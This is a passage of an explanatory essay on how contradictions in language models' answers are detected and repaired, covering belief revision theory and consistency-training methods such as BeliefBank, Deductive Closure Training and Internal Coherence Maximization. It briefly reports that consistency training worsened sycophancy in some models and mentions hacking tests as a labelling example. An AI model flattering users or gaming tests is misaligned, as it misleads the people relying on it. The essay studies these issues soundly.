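# How to resolve contradictions in an AI system's beliefs during training

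## What it means for a trained model to contradict itself

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. People use these models to answer factual questions, and a model that answers enough of them will eventually give answers that cannot all be true. Researchers have built procedures that search a model's answers for such conflicts and repair them, making the set of answers consistent. Some then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the repaired answers.

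Since the mid-1980s, logicians and computer scientists have studied how a set of beliefs should change when some of them must be given up. This field, called belief revision, grew partly out of work on updating databases and partly out of philosophers' interest in how scientific theories develop. Its theorems are about idealised reasoners, and whether they are useful for a trained network depends in part on what counts as a belief of the network.

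### Reading a belief off a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does not directly assign a probability to a statement being true. To get a number for a statement such as "this mushroom is a death cap", a researcher has to ask the model whether the statement is true and see how the probability divides between agreeing and disagreeing.

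Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, work this out most carefully. Take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to it ("yes", "indeed" and so on). Call the total as(p). Add up the ways of dissenting and call that total ds(p). The model's confidence in p is

$$\text{confidence}(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

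The denominator includes only affirmative and negative replies because models often give neither. Suppose a model assigns 40 percent of its probability to affirmative replies, 10 percent to negative ones, and the remaining 50 percent to saying it cannot comment. Its confidence is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, compared with 0.40 if we used the probability of an affirmative reply alone.

In practice, nobody lists every way of saying yes. Hofweber and colleagues compare "yes" with "no" as an approximation. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares a few spellings of "true" and "yes" with the matching spellings of "false" and "no". Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, first show the model a few correctly labelled statements and then compare its scores for "true" and "false". All of these methods treat a model's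 belief as a statement that the model, when asked, assigns a high probability of being true, with the threshold set by convention. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, store each belief as a sentence, a true-or-false label and a strength, for example "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9.

The probability a model gives an answer depends on how that probability is measured. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) put 480 pairs of questions to the open model Qwen3.8-27B. One question in each pair asked whether a label fits a text, and the other asked whether it does not fit. They took probabilities both from the model's first token and from a number the model wrote out. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to one. With first-token probabilities, the sums differed from one by 0.293 on average and were mostly too low. With written probabilities, they differed by 0.122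 on average, and the average sum was slightly above one. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has no single probability for an answer, so any report of what a model believes needs to state the method used to ask it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it makes sense to attribute beliefs to language models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments) and asked for 16 different judgments or decisions about each case. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is decent evidence that a capable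 model behaves as if it had a single opinion on a given question. It is not evidence about whether the model's opinions on different questions are consistent with each other, because all 16 prompts concerned the same unknown. It also does not settle whether the norms of logic apply to such states, which some philosophers doubt.

### Why the answers conflict

The procedure runs the network separately on the text of each question, and nothing connects one run to the next. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) points out that the axioms of probability cannot by themselves force separate runs to agree. The training text also comes from many authors who contradict one another, and Hofweber and colleagues note that a model that fits such text well may give both a statement and its negation a probability above 50 percent.

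The simplest test is therefore to compare the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its opposite, which should sum to 1. Imel and Qi ran a simulation in which copies of the small open model Qwen3-4B estimated the probability of a claim after seeing their own earlier estimates and those of their neighbours. They then restated the claim as its complement, replaced every probability p in the request with 1 − p, and asked again. Over 2,304 such states, the paired answers summed to 1.18 on average. In a separate set of 24 small situations with exactly two possible outcomes (a token is red or it is blue), all three small models they tried failed the check, and the error was two to ten times as large as the shift caused by an ordinary paraphrase.

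The larger model that Li and colleagues tested made the opposite error. Judged by its first token, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Size and training evidently matter, since Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied this requirement almost perfectly. The problem is more widespread when the answer is a word or phrase instead of a yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), open and commercial models changed their answer in only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases when the question was negated. The more confident the open models were in an answer, the less likely they were to change it.

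A model can answer individual questions correctly and still contradict itself when they are reworded. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions of elementary logic and rephrased each in four ways, for instance by turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested in April 2026, answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them. If its errors had been independent and as rare as on the originals, that figure would have been about 95 percent, so the rewording itself was changing the answers. A model built for step-by-step reasoning, o4-mini, got all five versions right for 96.9 percent. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 percent with reasoning switched on, because it began to answer "cannot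 be determined" to questions about "all" and "some" that it had previously got right. The measure counts any wrong answer against the model, including an unwarranted "cannot be determined", so it is somewhat stricter than a count of contradictions.

Negations and rewordings are easy to check mechanically, but many contradictions can be detected only with a further fact. Kassner and colleagues asked a question-answering model whether a swallow has gills, and it answered "yes". When they put its own earlier answer, that a swallow is not a fish, before the same question, it answered "no". The model already had the information it needed to correct the mistake but had not used it the first time. Akyürek and colleagues observe more generally that models are unreliable at judging single facts but fairly reliable at judging how one statement bears on another, which makes repair look feasible.

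### Worlds, consistency and the mushroom

A small invented case will serve to compare the methods. Someone shows a model a description of a wild mushroom and asks about three statements:

- "This mushroom is a death cap" (a deadly species): confidence 0.80.
- "This mushroom is safe to eat": confidence 0.85.
- "Death caps are not safe to eat": confidence 0.90.

The model believes all three statements by any ordinary threshold. To define the problem exactly, logicians use the idea of a world, which assigns true or false to every basic statement under consideration. The two basic statements here are that the mushroom is a death cap and that it is safe, so there are four worlds. The third statement, applied to this mushroom, combines the other two: if it is a death cap, it is not safe.

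| World | It is a death cap | It is safe to eat | If a death cap, then not safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

A collection of statements is consistent if at least one world makes all of them true. A statement is a logical consequence of a collection if it is true in every world where the whole collection is true. Each pair of the model's beliefs is consistent. World 1 makes both statements about the mushroom true, world 2 makes the death cap statement and the rule true, and world 3 makes the safety statement and the rule true. But the three beliefs together are inconsistent, because no row has "true" in all three columns. The negation of each belief is therefore a logical consequence of the other two.

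So the model has to give up at least one of the three, and logic gives no reason to pick one over another. The mushroom gets thrown away if the model drops "safe to eat" and cooked if it drops "death cap". Dropping the rule leaves the model believing in an edible death cap, which is absurd to anyone who knows about mushrooms but consistent. The model could also give up both statements about the mushroom and keep only the rule. "Death cap" has the lowest confidence, by 0.05, but that is a reason to give it up only if we add some further principle. The finding that models judge relations better than facts would be an empirical reason to keep the rule, not a logical one.

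The model's confidences are also inconsistent, whatever threshold we use for belief. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a graded form of consequence for language models, in which the degree to which A entails B is 1 minus the probability of the worlds where A is true and B is false. On this reading, a confidence of 0.90 in the rule gives world 1 a probability of 0.10. But if "death cap" has probability 0.80 and "safe" has 0.85, then world 1, where both are true, must have a probability of at least 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65. No assignment of probabilities to the four worlds yields all three of the model's numbers. Moderate confidence in each of three statements can be consistent even when the statements can't all be true. For example, spreading the probability equally over worlds 1, 2 and 3 gives each of the model's statements a probability of two-thirds.

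How we write down a model's beliefs also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes belief sets from belief bases. A belief set contains all its own logical consequences, so anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. No actual reasoner believes every consequence of their beliefs, and the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading a belief set as what someone is committed to believing. A belief base is a finite list of only the beliefs held explicitly.

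Contradictions show the difference between a belief set and a belief base. If a collection of statements is inconsistent, no world makes all of them true, so every statement is trivially true in all the worlds that do, and therefore follows from the collection. The belief set of the mushroom model would contain every sentence in the language, and so would the belief set of a model that contradicts itself about swallows. Because all inconsistent belief sets are identical, they don't show which beliefs conflicted. Inconsistent belief bases can differ, and a researcher can search the list of statements in one for those that conflict. Questioning a model produces a list of this sort.

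Bases also record which beliefs rest on which. Suppose one model lists "death cap" and "not safe" as separate beliefs, while another lists "death cap" and the rule. The two lists have the same logical consequences. But if both models then learn that the mushroom is not a death cap, the first still believes it is not safe, while the second has lost its only reason to believe that.

### Three different tasks

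"Resolving the contradiction" can mean several things, and the mushroom looks different under each.

Suppose the model had believed only that the mushroom is safe and that death caps are not, and an expert examining it then identifies it as a death cap. This calls for revision, which means adding a new statement to a set of beliefs while keeping the set consistent. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* lists the principles that usually govern revision: the new statement is accepted because it is more reliable than the old ones, the result must be consistent, and the beliefs should change as little as possible. The model must therefore accept that the mushroom is a death cap and give up either the belief that it is safe or the rule that death caps are not. The principle of minimal change can't settle which one to give up without a way to measure the size of a change.

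If the model already holds all three beliefs and none has special authority, none can serve as the basis for revising the others. The task is then to remove enough of the more dispensable beliefs to make the list consistent, which logicians call consolidation. Consolidation makes sense only for belief bases, because nothing in an inconsistent belief set distinguishes the dispensable beliefs from the rest.

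The statements may also have come from different sources, with "death cap" from a field guide, "safe" from a post on a foraging forum, and the rule from a textbook. Each source is consistent on its own, and they conflict only when put together. Merging combines them into one consistent result. Konieczny recommends it when there are several belief bases, or several equally reliable pieces of information. Merging can take into account who asserted what and how many others agreed, which a bare list of statements doesn't include.

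Anyone designing a training method has to choose between revision and consolidation, and the two can differ by only one setting. The procedure of Akyürek and colleagues performs revision when the starting statement comes from a trusted source, because it keeps that statement labeled "true" and discards whatever conflicts with it. If the model wrote the starting statement itself, the procedure can label it false like any other statement, which is closer to consolidation.

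Researchers have developed five approaches to these tasks. Consistency-based fine-tuning searches for the most consistent set of statements or labels and trains the model on it. The theory that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985 (AGM) ranks beliefs by how reluctant one should be to give them up, and gives up as little as possible. Work on truth-tracking, much of it from learning theory, judges a revision rule by whether it eventually identifies the true world, which consistency does not guarantee. Belief merging treats the contradiction as a disagreement between sources and looks for a fair or reliable way to combine them. Probabilistic methods keep every statement and adjust the confidence in each until the confidences are consistent with one another.

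These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether a fine-tuned model follows the rule its trainers intended. The second is whether removing contradictions makes a model more accurate. It does not necessarily do so, since, as Imel and Qi remark, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything never contradicts itself about a statement and its negation. The third is whether people can choose between the rules on evidence alone, or whether the choice depends on which mistakes they would rather make, such as throwing away a good mushroom or eating a bad one.

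## Fine-tuning on the most coherent set of statements

Engineers have mostly treated a model's contradictions as a source of training data. Akyürek and colleagues describe a model that cannot answer how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died. If the prompt adds that Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977, the same model can answer, and it can also infer that he did not live in the 21st century. They attribute the first failure to the training objective, which raises the probability of sentences in the training text but does not directly raise the probability of sentences that follow from them. If they are right, a model can work out some of those consequences itself, a program can look for contradictions among them, and the statements that remain can serve as training labels without anyone checking facts.

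### Repairing the answers and leaving the model alone

The first systems of this kind changed only a record of the model's answers. To build BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues asked a question-answering model called Macaw true-or-false questions about 85 animals and plants. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Each answer is weighted by the model's confidence in it, and each rule has a weight too. A weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for the assignment of true and false that minimizes the total weight of the rules broken and the answers overturned.

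For the mushroom, the penalty is 0.80 for overturning "death cap", 0.85 for overturning "safe to eat" and 0.90 for breaking the rule. The solver therefore overturns "death cap". This result depends on how heavily answers are weighted relative to rules. Kassner and colleagues multiplied all the answer weights by a constant, which they tuned on a separate part of their data. If that constant were 1.2, the penalties for overturning the two answers would be 0.96 and 1.02, so the solver would break the rule instead and keep both "death cap" and "safe to eat".

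On the animals and plants, the solver raised consistency, the share of rules the system obeys among those whose condition it believes, from 72.5 to 96.0 percent. It also raised the F1 score, which penalises both accepting false statements and missing true ones, from 69.3 to 85.8. The gain came partly because Macaw's main fault was accepting false statements, which rules against belonging to two incompatible categories are well suited to correct. Macaw accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. It also believed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Giving up "plant" would have clashed with its belief that a pine is a tree, so the solver gave up "vertebrate".

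The same arithmetic can go wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver overturned this because rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules based on such facts each slightly favored "cat". Adding penalties generally lets several weak pieces of evidence outweigh a strong one. Overturning two answers with confidence 0.55 adds a penalty of 1.10, while overturning one with confidence 0.99 adds only 0.99, so the solver will overturn the stronger answer to keep the other two. If it multiplied probabilities instead, keeping the strong answer and dropping the two weak ones would be about 66 times as likely as the reverse.

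BeliefBank also needs people to write the rules. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) took the rules from the model as well. In one example, the model was asked whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. It judged both answers true and was more confident about the spider. Their system, REFLEX, has the model generate reasons why each possible answer might be true, checks whether the model accepts each reason and the step from the reasons to the answer, and then does the same for the reasons themselves. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. A typical question ends up with more than 350 statements, and a solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. In the giraffe example, this process uncovers the model's belief that a spider is a rodent, and the repaired set of beliefs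 gives the right answer.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 85.7–88.2 percent to about 96 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9 percent on one set, 74.0 to 75.0 on another, and 80.2 to 80.0 on the third. The two systems used different models, questions and scores, so the comparison is loose, but an obvious reason for the difference is that rules written by people add outside information, whereas a model's own rules add its own mistakes. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. About 30 percent involved a missing rule, such as that someone with two lungs can survive losing one, and about 30 percent involved a false belief that nothing in the graph outweighed. In one case, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing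 is a kind of movement.

BeliefBank and REFLEX both leave the network's weights unchanged. In BeliefBank this was deliberate, because fine-tuning can harm a model's performance on other tasks. As a result, the solver has to run again for every new question, and the model still contradicts itself without it. Kassner and colleagues suggested feeding the repaired beliefs back into the model in future work.

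### Deductive Closure Training

Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the most coherent set of statements in 2024. They named their method after deductive closure, which is everything that follows from a set of statements.

The procedure starts with a seed statement, which in the unsupervised version comes from the model itself. One prompt asks the model for statements that the seed implies, and another asks for similar-looking statements that contradict it. In an optional double-check, the model judges again whether each new statement really follows or really conflicts, and the program discards the doubtful ones. The model then gives a confidence for every statement in the group, including the seed. Finally, the program chooses the most probable consistent assignment of truth values:

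$$T^* = \arg\max_{T}\; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is a statement, $t_j$ is its candidate truth value, and $p(t_j \mid r_j)$ is the probability the model gives to that value. The factor $c(T)$ is 1 if the assignment $T$ is consistent and 0 if it is not. If the seed is true, the assignment is consistent only when all the seed's implications are true and all its contradictions are false. If the seed is false, the other statements can have any truth values. With one implication and one contradiction, five of the eight possible assignments are consistent, and the seed is false in four of those five.

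The last step is to fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking tasks, the statements marked false are also useful as examples of claims the model should label "false".

Suppose the seed is "this mushroom is safe to eat" and the model generates "this mushroom is a death cap" as a contradiction. The two conflict because of the rule that death caps are not safe, so that rule stays fixed.

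| Safe to eat | Death cap | Consistent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |
| true | false | yes | 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 |
| false | true | yes | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 |
| false | false | yes | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 |

The procedure picks the second row and trains the model to believe that the mushroom is safe. The choice was close, since the three consistent rows add up to 0.32 and the second row has 53 percent of that. But the training label is "true", the same as it would be if the second row had 99 percent. Akyürek and colleagues mention a version that would keep the probabilities but did not test it.

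The product also treats each statement as separate evidence. Suppose the model generates a second contradiction, "this mushroom is *Amanita phalloides*", which is the Latin name of the death cap, again with confidence 0.80. The score for "safe" falls to 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.034, while the score for "death cap" under both names is 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.096. "Death cap" now wins, although the second statement adds no new information about the mushroom. This could easily happen in practice, since Akyürek and colleagues found that most of the generated implications on one of their datasets were paraphrases or trivial.

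The method was tested on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. The main test was CREAK, a collection of claims about people, places and things that the model has to label true or false.

| Procedure | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| Prompting with four labelled examples, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on confident seeds only | 80.0% |
| Training on seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
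| Full procedure | 83.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training the model on its own confident claims (the seeds). Adding implications and contradictions without checking them against each other gave a lower score than the seeds alone, but adding the consistency step raised the score above that of the seeds alone. The full procedure beat "seeds only" by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance because the scores are averages of three runs with a spread of about three to five points. The drop in contradictions is clearer. On 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values (such as "Zendaya grew up in the US" and "Zendaya grew up in Scotland"), the untrained model called both claims true in 34.4 percent of pairs, and the trained model did so in 19.2 percent. The share of pairs with both labels right rose from 36.8 to 49.6 percent.

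Training also did better than repairing answers one at a time. When the program generated statements around each test claim and used them only to choose a label, as BeliefBank and REFLEX do, accuracy was 77.7 percent. Fine-tuning the model on generated statements about the same test claims, without their correct labels, raised accuracy to 85.5 percent, possibly because a network trained on many repaired groups can learn patterns the groups share, whereas the solver handles only one group at a time.

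The same procedure can update a model with new facts if a trusted seed is held true. Akyürek and colleagues gave the model invented facts and asked questions that required combining them with something it already knew. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten such facts, the model answered 0.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 41.7 percent for the best version of their method. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 4.1 and 15.4 percent. They also tested the method on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned who someone's mother is cannot say who that woman's child is. On reversed questions about parents and children, accuracy was 2.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3 percent with their method. The figures were only 3.7 and 10.7 percent when the model had to name a person from a description after learning sentences that gave the name first and the description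 second.

The method depends on the model's ability to judge what follows from what, and an audit by Akyürek and colleagues gives only moderate evidence of that ability. Of 100 generated implications and contradictions, 74 were valid. The double-check removed about two-thirds of the statements, and 27 of the 33 that remained were valid. For the invented facts, only about a third of the "implications" followed strictly, though most were plausible. For example, the model inferred that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was born in Finland after being told that he is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular there. That is a reasonable guess, but the procedure treats it as a deduction and trains the model to state it as fact.

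### Putting the rule into the loss

Deductive Closure Training decides which statements are true and then trains the model on them. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, train directly on the rule. They use a semantic loss, a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives to worlds where the rule is false. They compute that probability as if the model's confidences in separate statements were independent. Only one of the four mushroom worlds breaks the rule, the one with a death cap that is safe to eat, so the loss is

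$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(1 - 0.80 \times 0.85) = -\log 0.32 \approx 1.14$$

Training changes the weights to make this number smaller. Lowering either confidence does that, so training pushes both down, "death cap" slightly harder than "safe". No one has to decide which statement is true. But the loss doesn't prevent the model from ending up with low confidence in both, whatever the mushroom is.

The same problem arises for any rule of the form "if A then B", which is satisfied whenever A is false. A model could satisfy every rule about dogs by classifying nothing as a dog. Calanzone and colleagues therefore add known facts to the rules. If "a daffodil is a flower" is fixed as true, the model can satisfy "flowers are mortal" only by treating "a daffodil is mortal" as true.

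Calanzone and colleagues used the BeliefBank data and a version of Macaw. They trained the model on seven animals and plants and tested it on 85 others. Before training, the model had an F1 score of 0.81 and satisfied 83 percent of the rules that applied. After training on some of the facts together with the rules, it had an F1 score of 0.96 and satisfied 99 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts gave an F1 score of only 0.03. About nine in ten of the facts were false, and the model learned to label nearly everything false. When they trained on three-quarters of all the facts instead, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as their method. Rules seem to help mainly when facts are scarce, and in this experiment people had supplied the rules.

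### Training only on answers the model confirms

The simplest way to handle contradictions in training is to discard them. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) calls a model generator-validator consistent if it confirms its own answers. The paper's training procedure has a model answer a question, asks the same model whether the answer is correct, and fine-tunes it on the pairs in which the answer and the judgment agree.

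A model that called every answer correct would pass this test. For some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore ask the model for both right and deliberately wrong answers, then test whether it can tell them apart. For others, they have it choose between two texts in random order. By these measures, GPT-4 was consistent 76 percent of the time in June 2023. Three rounds of training raised the average for a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, from 65.1 to 94.1 percent across six tasks. One round on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left it at 63.4 percent, so the improvement came from filtering out the inconsistent pairs.

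This procedure leaves contradictions, such as the one about the mushroom, out of the training data without determining which half is right. It improves quality only if agreement is a sign of correctness. This was often the case, as the model's answers and judgments both improved on most tasks. But consistency could keep rising after quality began to fall. In one task, the model had to change one number in an equation to reach a given total. The share of correct answers rose from 44.1 to 63.1 percent after the first round, then fell to 47.5 percent by the end of the third. Over those last two rounds, consistency on the task rose from 82.4 to 97.0 percent.

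Later methods compare scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *RankAlign* (2025) aims to make a model rank possible answers in the same order whether it is producing or judging them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) adds a correction for word frequency, because the probability of producing an answer depends partly on how common its words are. This correction, in a method called FLORA, increased the correlation between the two sets of scores by up to 27 points over the strongest earlier method. It also improved the model's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones as it produced them, by up to 7.3 points. The phrase "validator-to-generator" reflects the choice to use the model's judgments to correct its answers.

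*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for consistency training. It defines a function $\phi$ that scores a group of answers together, for example 0 if they fit and −1 if they conflict, and proposes training models to raise its average value. Deductive Closure Training then resembles one step towards the nearest set of probabilities that satisfies the constraint, and generator-validator training amounts to fine-tuning on groups of answers that already satisfy it. Pres and colleagues would always combine this with an ordinary training objective, since a model can satisfy many consistency requirements trivially, for instance by giving the same answer every time. They also cite experiments on specially built models in which consistency training worsened sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), which is also consistent in a sense if the model always does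 it.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

All these methods check a statement against a few closely related ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole dataset at once so that each label is easy to predict from the others. ICM is meant for tasks that are too hard for people to label reliably. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and a set of unlabelled examples, such as 2,560 possibly incorrect solutions to arithmetic problems.

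The measure of coherence here is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and see how much probability it gives to the hidden label. Repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled dataset, $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ is its label. The sum is high if the labels all follow a single concept that the model can infer from examples. For instance, the labels predict each other well if honesty is labelled more harmless than lying and writing correct code is labelled more harmless than hacking the tests, but not if honesty is favoured in the first case and hacking the tests in the second.

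Labelling everything "true" would also make every label easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a count of logical conflicts, $I(D)$, using very simple rules. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right, and response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. At 50, conflicts affect the score very little. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 50 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 29 points, while a conflicting pair subtracts only 2, because the sum counts it in both orders. This helps explain why they found many conflicts left over when they only maximised this score, and needed a separate step to remove them.

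Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example and gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels. If the new label conflicts with an old one, ConsistencyFix tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the highest score. ICM accepts the result if the total score has gone up. If the score has gone down, ICM may still accept the result, but is less likely to when the drop is larger or the search is further along. This is a version of simulated annealing, a standard search technique that allows some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. ICM repairs conflicts before computing the score because it would otherwise reject a correct new label that clashes with several wrong old ones.

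This method can use similar cases to choose the mushroom's label when logic alone can't. Suppose the mushroom were one of several hundred specimens, and the search had already labelled others with white gills and a sac at the base of the stem as death caps. If this mushroom shared those features, "death cap" would become easy to predict from the other labels, and the method could choose that label even though the model had started out slightly more confident in "safe".

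Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to arithmetic problems, and in TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the last task, it guesses which of two blog posts was written by a man. The table gives the model's accuracy on new examples after it learned from each set of labels.

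| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

ICM did better than the Alpaca labels, which came from single human annotators. It came within about one point of the other three sets of labels, which came from the benchmarks, without using any of them. On the author-gender task, five people got only 60 percent right. ICM's results were good enough that Wen and colleagues suspected the labels had leaked. They ran the method again on files with the labels deleted, and one of the researchers reproduced the findings with separate code.

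Wen and colleagues also took correct labels and introduced random errors until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models learned much less from these than from ICM's labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same thing when they used ICM to predict how people in different countries and political groups would answer survey questions. They put the labels in the prompt as examples instead of fine-tuning on them. ICM's labels gave 71.7 percent accuracy on the international questions, compared with 71.2 percent for the real survey answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse than ICM's, no better than giving the model no examples. Coherent labels are evidently easier to learn from. This must also be true of their mistakes, since the model learns a slightly wrong concept from a mistake that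 fits the pattern, whereas a random mistake is mostly noise.

Logical consistency contributes less to ICM than the method's name might suggest. Removing the consistency rules made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every example the same label. The rules keep the search away from such useless solutions, and most of the remaining performance comes from mutual predictability.

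The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025. Wen and colleagues had its pretrained version label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on production-quality human labels. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The first assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. When the two assistants' reward models were tested directly, the one trained on human labels did better on average, mostly because the other was close to guessing on two hard sets of questions.

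Examples in this run were too long to fit together in a prompt, so Wen and colleagues divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. They also replaced ConsistencyFix with a cruder rule that keeps whichever of a group of conflicting labels the model is most confident about and changes the rest to fit. In the mushroom example, this rule keeps "safe to eat" (confidence 0.85) and rejects "death cap" (0.80).

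### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

ICM can only find concepts the model already has and readily connects with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because nothing pointed the model to this preference and making the labels agree with each other couldn't reveal it.

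This failure was harmless because the result was plainly useless. It is worse if the labels are coherent but follow a concept other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to provoke this. They took pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random, such as extra exclamation marks or a note that a character in the prompt agreed with it. Performance fell most for the most noticeable features. They also used statements by politicians, labelled for both truth and political leaning. Most methods sorted these by leaning when the task was to sort them by truth. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute, relabels the data repeatedly and, according to earlier work they cite,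 produces labels of similar accuracy. None of the methods they tried was reliable, and combining several or adding correct labels for easier tasks helped only partly.

The survey experiments show a milder version of the problem. ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and it made predictions worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues attribute such results to thin or unrepresentative training text. Their remedy is to ask people about the questions whose labels are hardest to predict from the other labels, which worked substantially better than asking about the same number of arbitrary questions. This is a sensible use of the method, since it collects evidence where coherence fails to settle the labels.

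A more basic difficulty with mutual predictability is that it can fail to favor the more probable set of labels. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, measure coherence by the joint probability of all the answers, which is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. They prove a guarantee for this measure that depends on how well the pretrained model approximates the source of the correct answers. ICM instead conditions every label on all the others. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to two statements both being true and 0.1 to both being false. The joint probability of "both true" is nine times that of "both false", but the two options tie on mutual predictability because in either case each label makes the other certain.

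Qiu and colleagues point out that philosophers have had the same argument about reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit. Some philosophers object that letting beliefs support each other in both directions is circular. The experiments suggest that ICM does not often have this problem. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them. But those corrections came from the model's background knowledge, and the scoring rule would have given some coherent but false sets of labels an equally high score.

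## Giving up as little as possible: AGM revision and entrenchment

Most of these training methods score the possible repairs and keep the best-scoring one. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson started instead with conditions that any reasonable change of belief should meet, and described procedures that meet them. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying "if" sentences. Logicians still compare new proposals with this framework, as *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) does with its own variations.

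### The case for minimal change

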